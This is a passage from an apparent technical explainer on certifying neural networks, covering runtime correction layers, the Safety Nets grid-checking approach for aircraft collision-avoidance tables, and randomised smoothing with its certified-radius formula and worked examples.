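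The guarantee holds for a network of any size because the layer checks only the current input and output. But the method needs rules that a program can check at run time. It cannot enforce φ1, which limits the value of a score instead of its rank. Such a simple check also cannot enforce local robustness, which depends on the network's outputs at other inputs. The corrected output may still be poor, since many outputs can satisfy the same rule.

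### Checking every point on a grid

If a system has few enough possible inputs, developers can check them all. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) does this for two simplified, open-source aircraft collision-avoidance systems, one for turns and one for climbs and descents. A Safety Net starts with a complete table of correct advisories and a small network trained to reproduce it. Developers run the network on every entry and copy the entries it gets wrong into a second, smaller table. In use, the system checks the smaller table first and runs the network only if the input isn't there.

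Networks with three to five hidden layers of roughly 50 to 100 neurons reproduced at least 97% of the original table. Together, the network and the table of mistakes took up almost 1,000 times less space than the original for turns and over 10 times less for climbs and descents. A less accurate network would still be safe but would need a larger table of mistakes. The savings may not carry over to real aircraft, because the full versions of these systems have up to 10,000 times as many possible states.

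The guarantee covers only the points on the grid. An aircraft's measured position almost always falls between them, so the system has to round each measurement to a grid point for the guarantee to apply. An earlier version of Safety Nets used verifiers on 304,000 boxes to cover continuous regions, but it considered only one speed for each aircraft. Both versions reproduce any errors in the original table. The approach cannot work for images, because even a coarse grid over 3,072 inputs has far too many points.

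### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify much larger image classifiers because it treats the network as a black box. It adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. A small change to the original image only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so a class with a large enough lead must remain the most common. Cullen and colleagues give the certified radius as:

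r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common class, and p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the radius is about 0.32. The radius limits the overall size of the change, not the change to each pixel. For a CIFAR-10 image, that radius covers every change of up to about 1.5/255 per pixel.

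The certificate is probabilistic because p₁ and p₂ are estimates from a sample. At 99.9% confidence, each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. Large radii also require many noisy copies. If the network assigns the same class to all 1,000 copies, p₁ is at least 0.993 at this confidence level, and the largest certifiable radius with σ = 0.25 is about 0.62. Using 100,000 copies raises that radius only to about 0.95.

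More noise gives a larger radius for the same p₁ and p₂, but it makes the images harder to classify. The guarantee applies to the combined vote, so the network on its own may still be easy to attack. Smoothing proves only that an answer stays the same near one input, so it cannot replace a verifier for rules such as φ3, which must hold throughout a large region, or for proving that a drone will settle into a hover.
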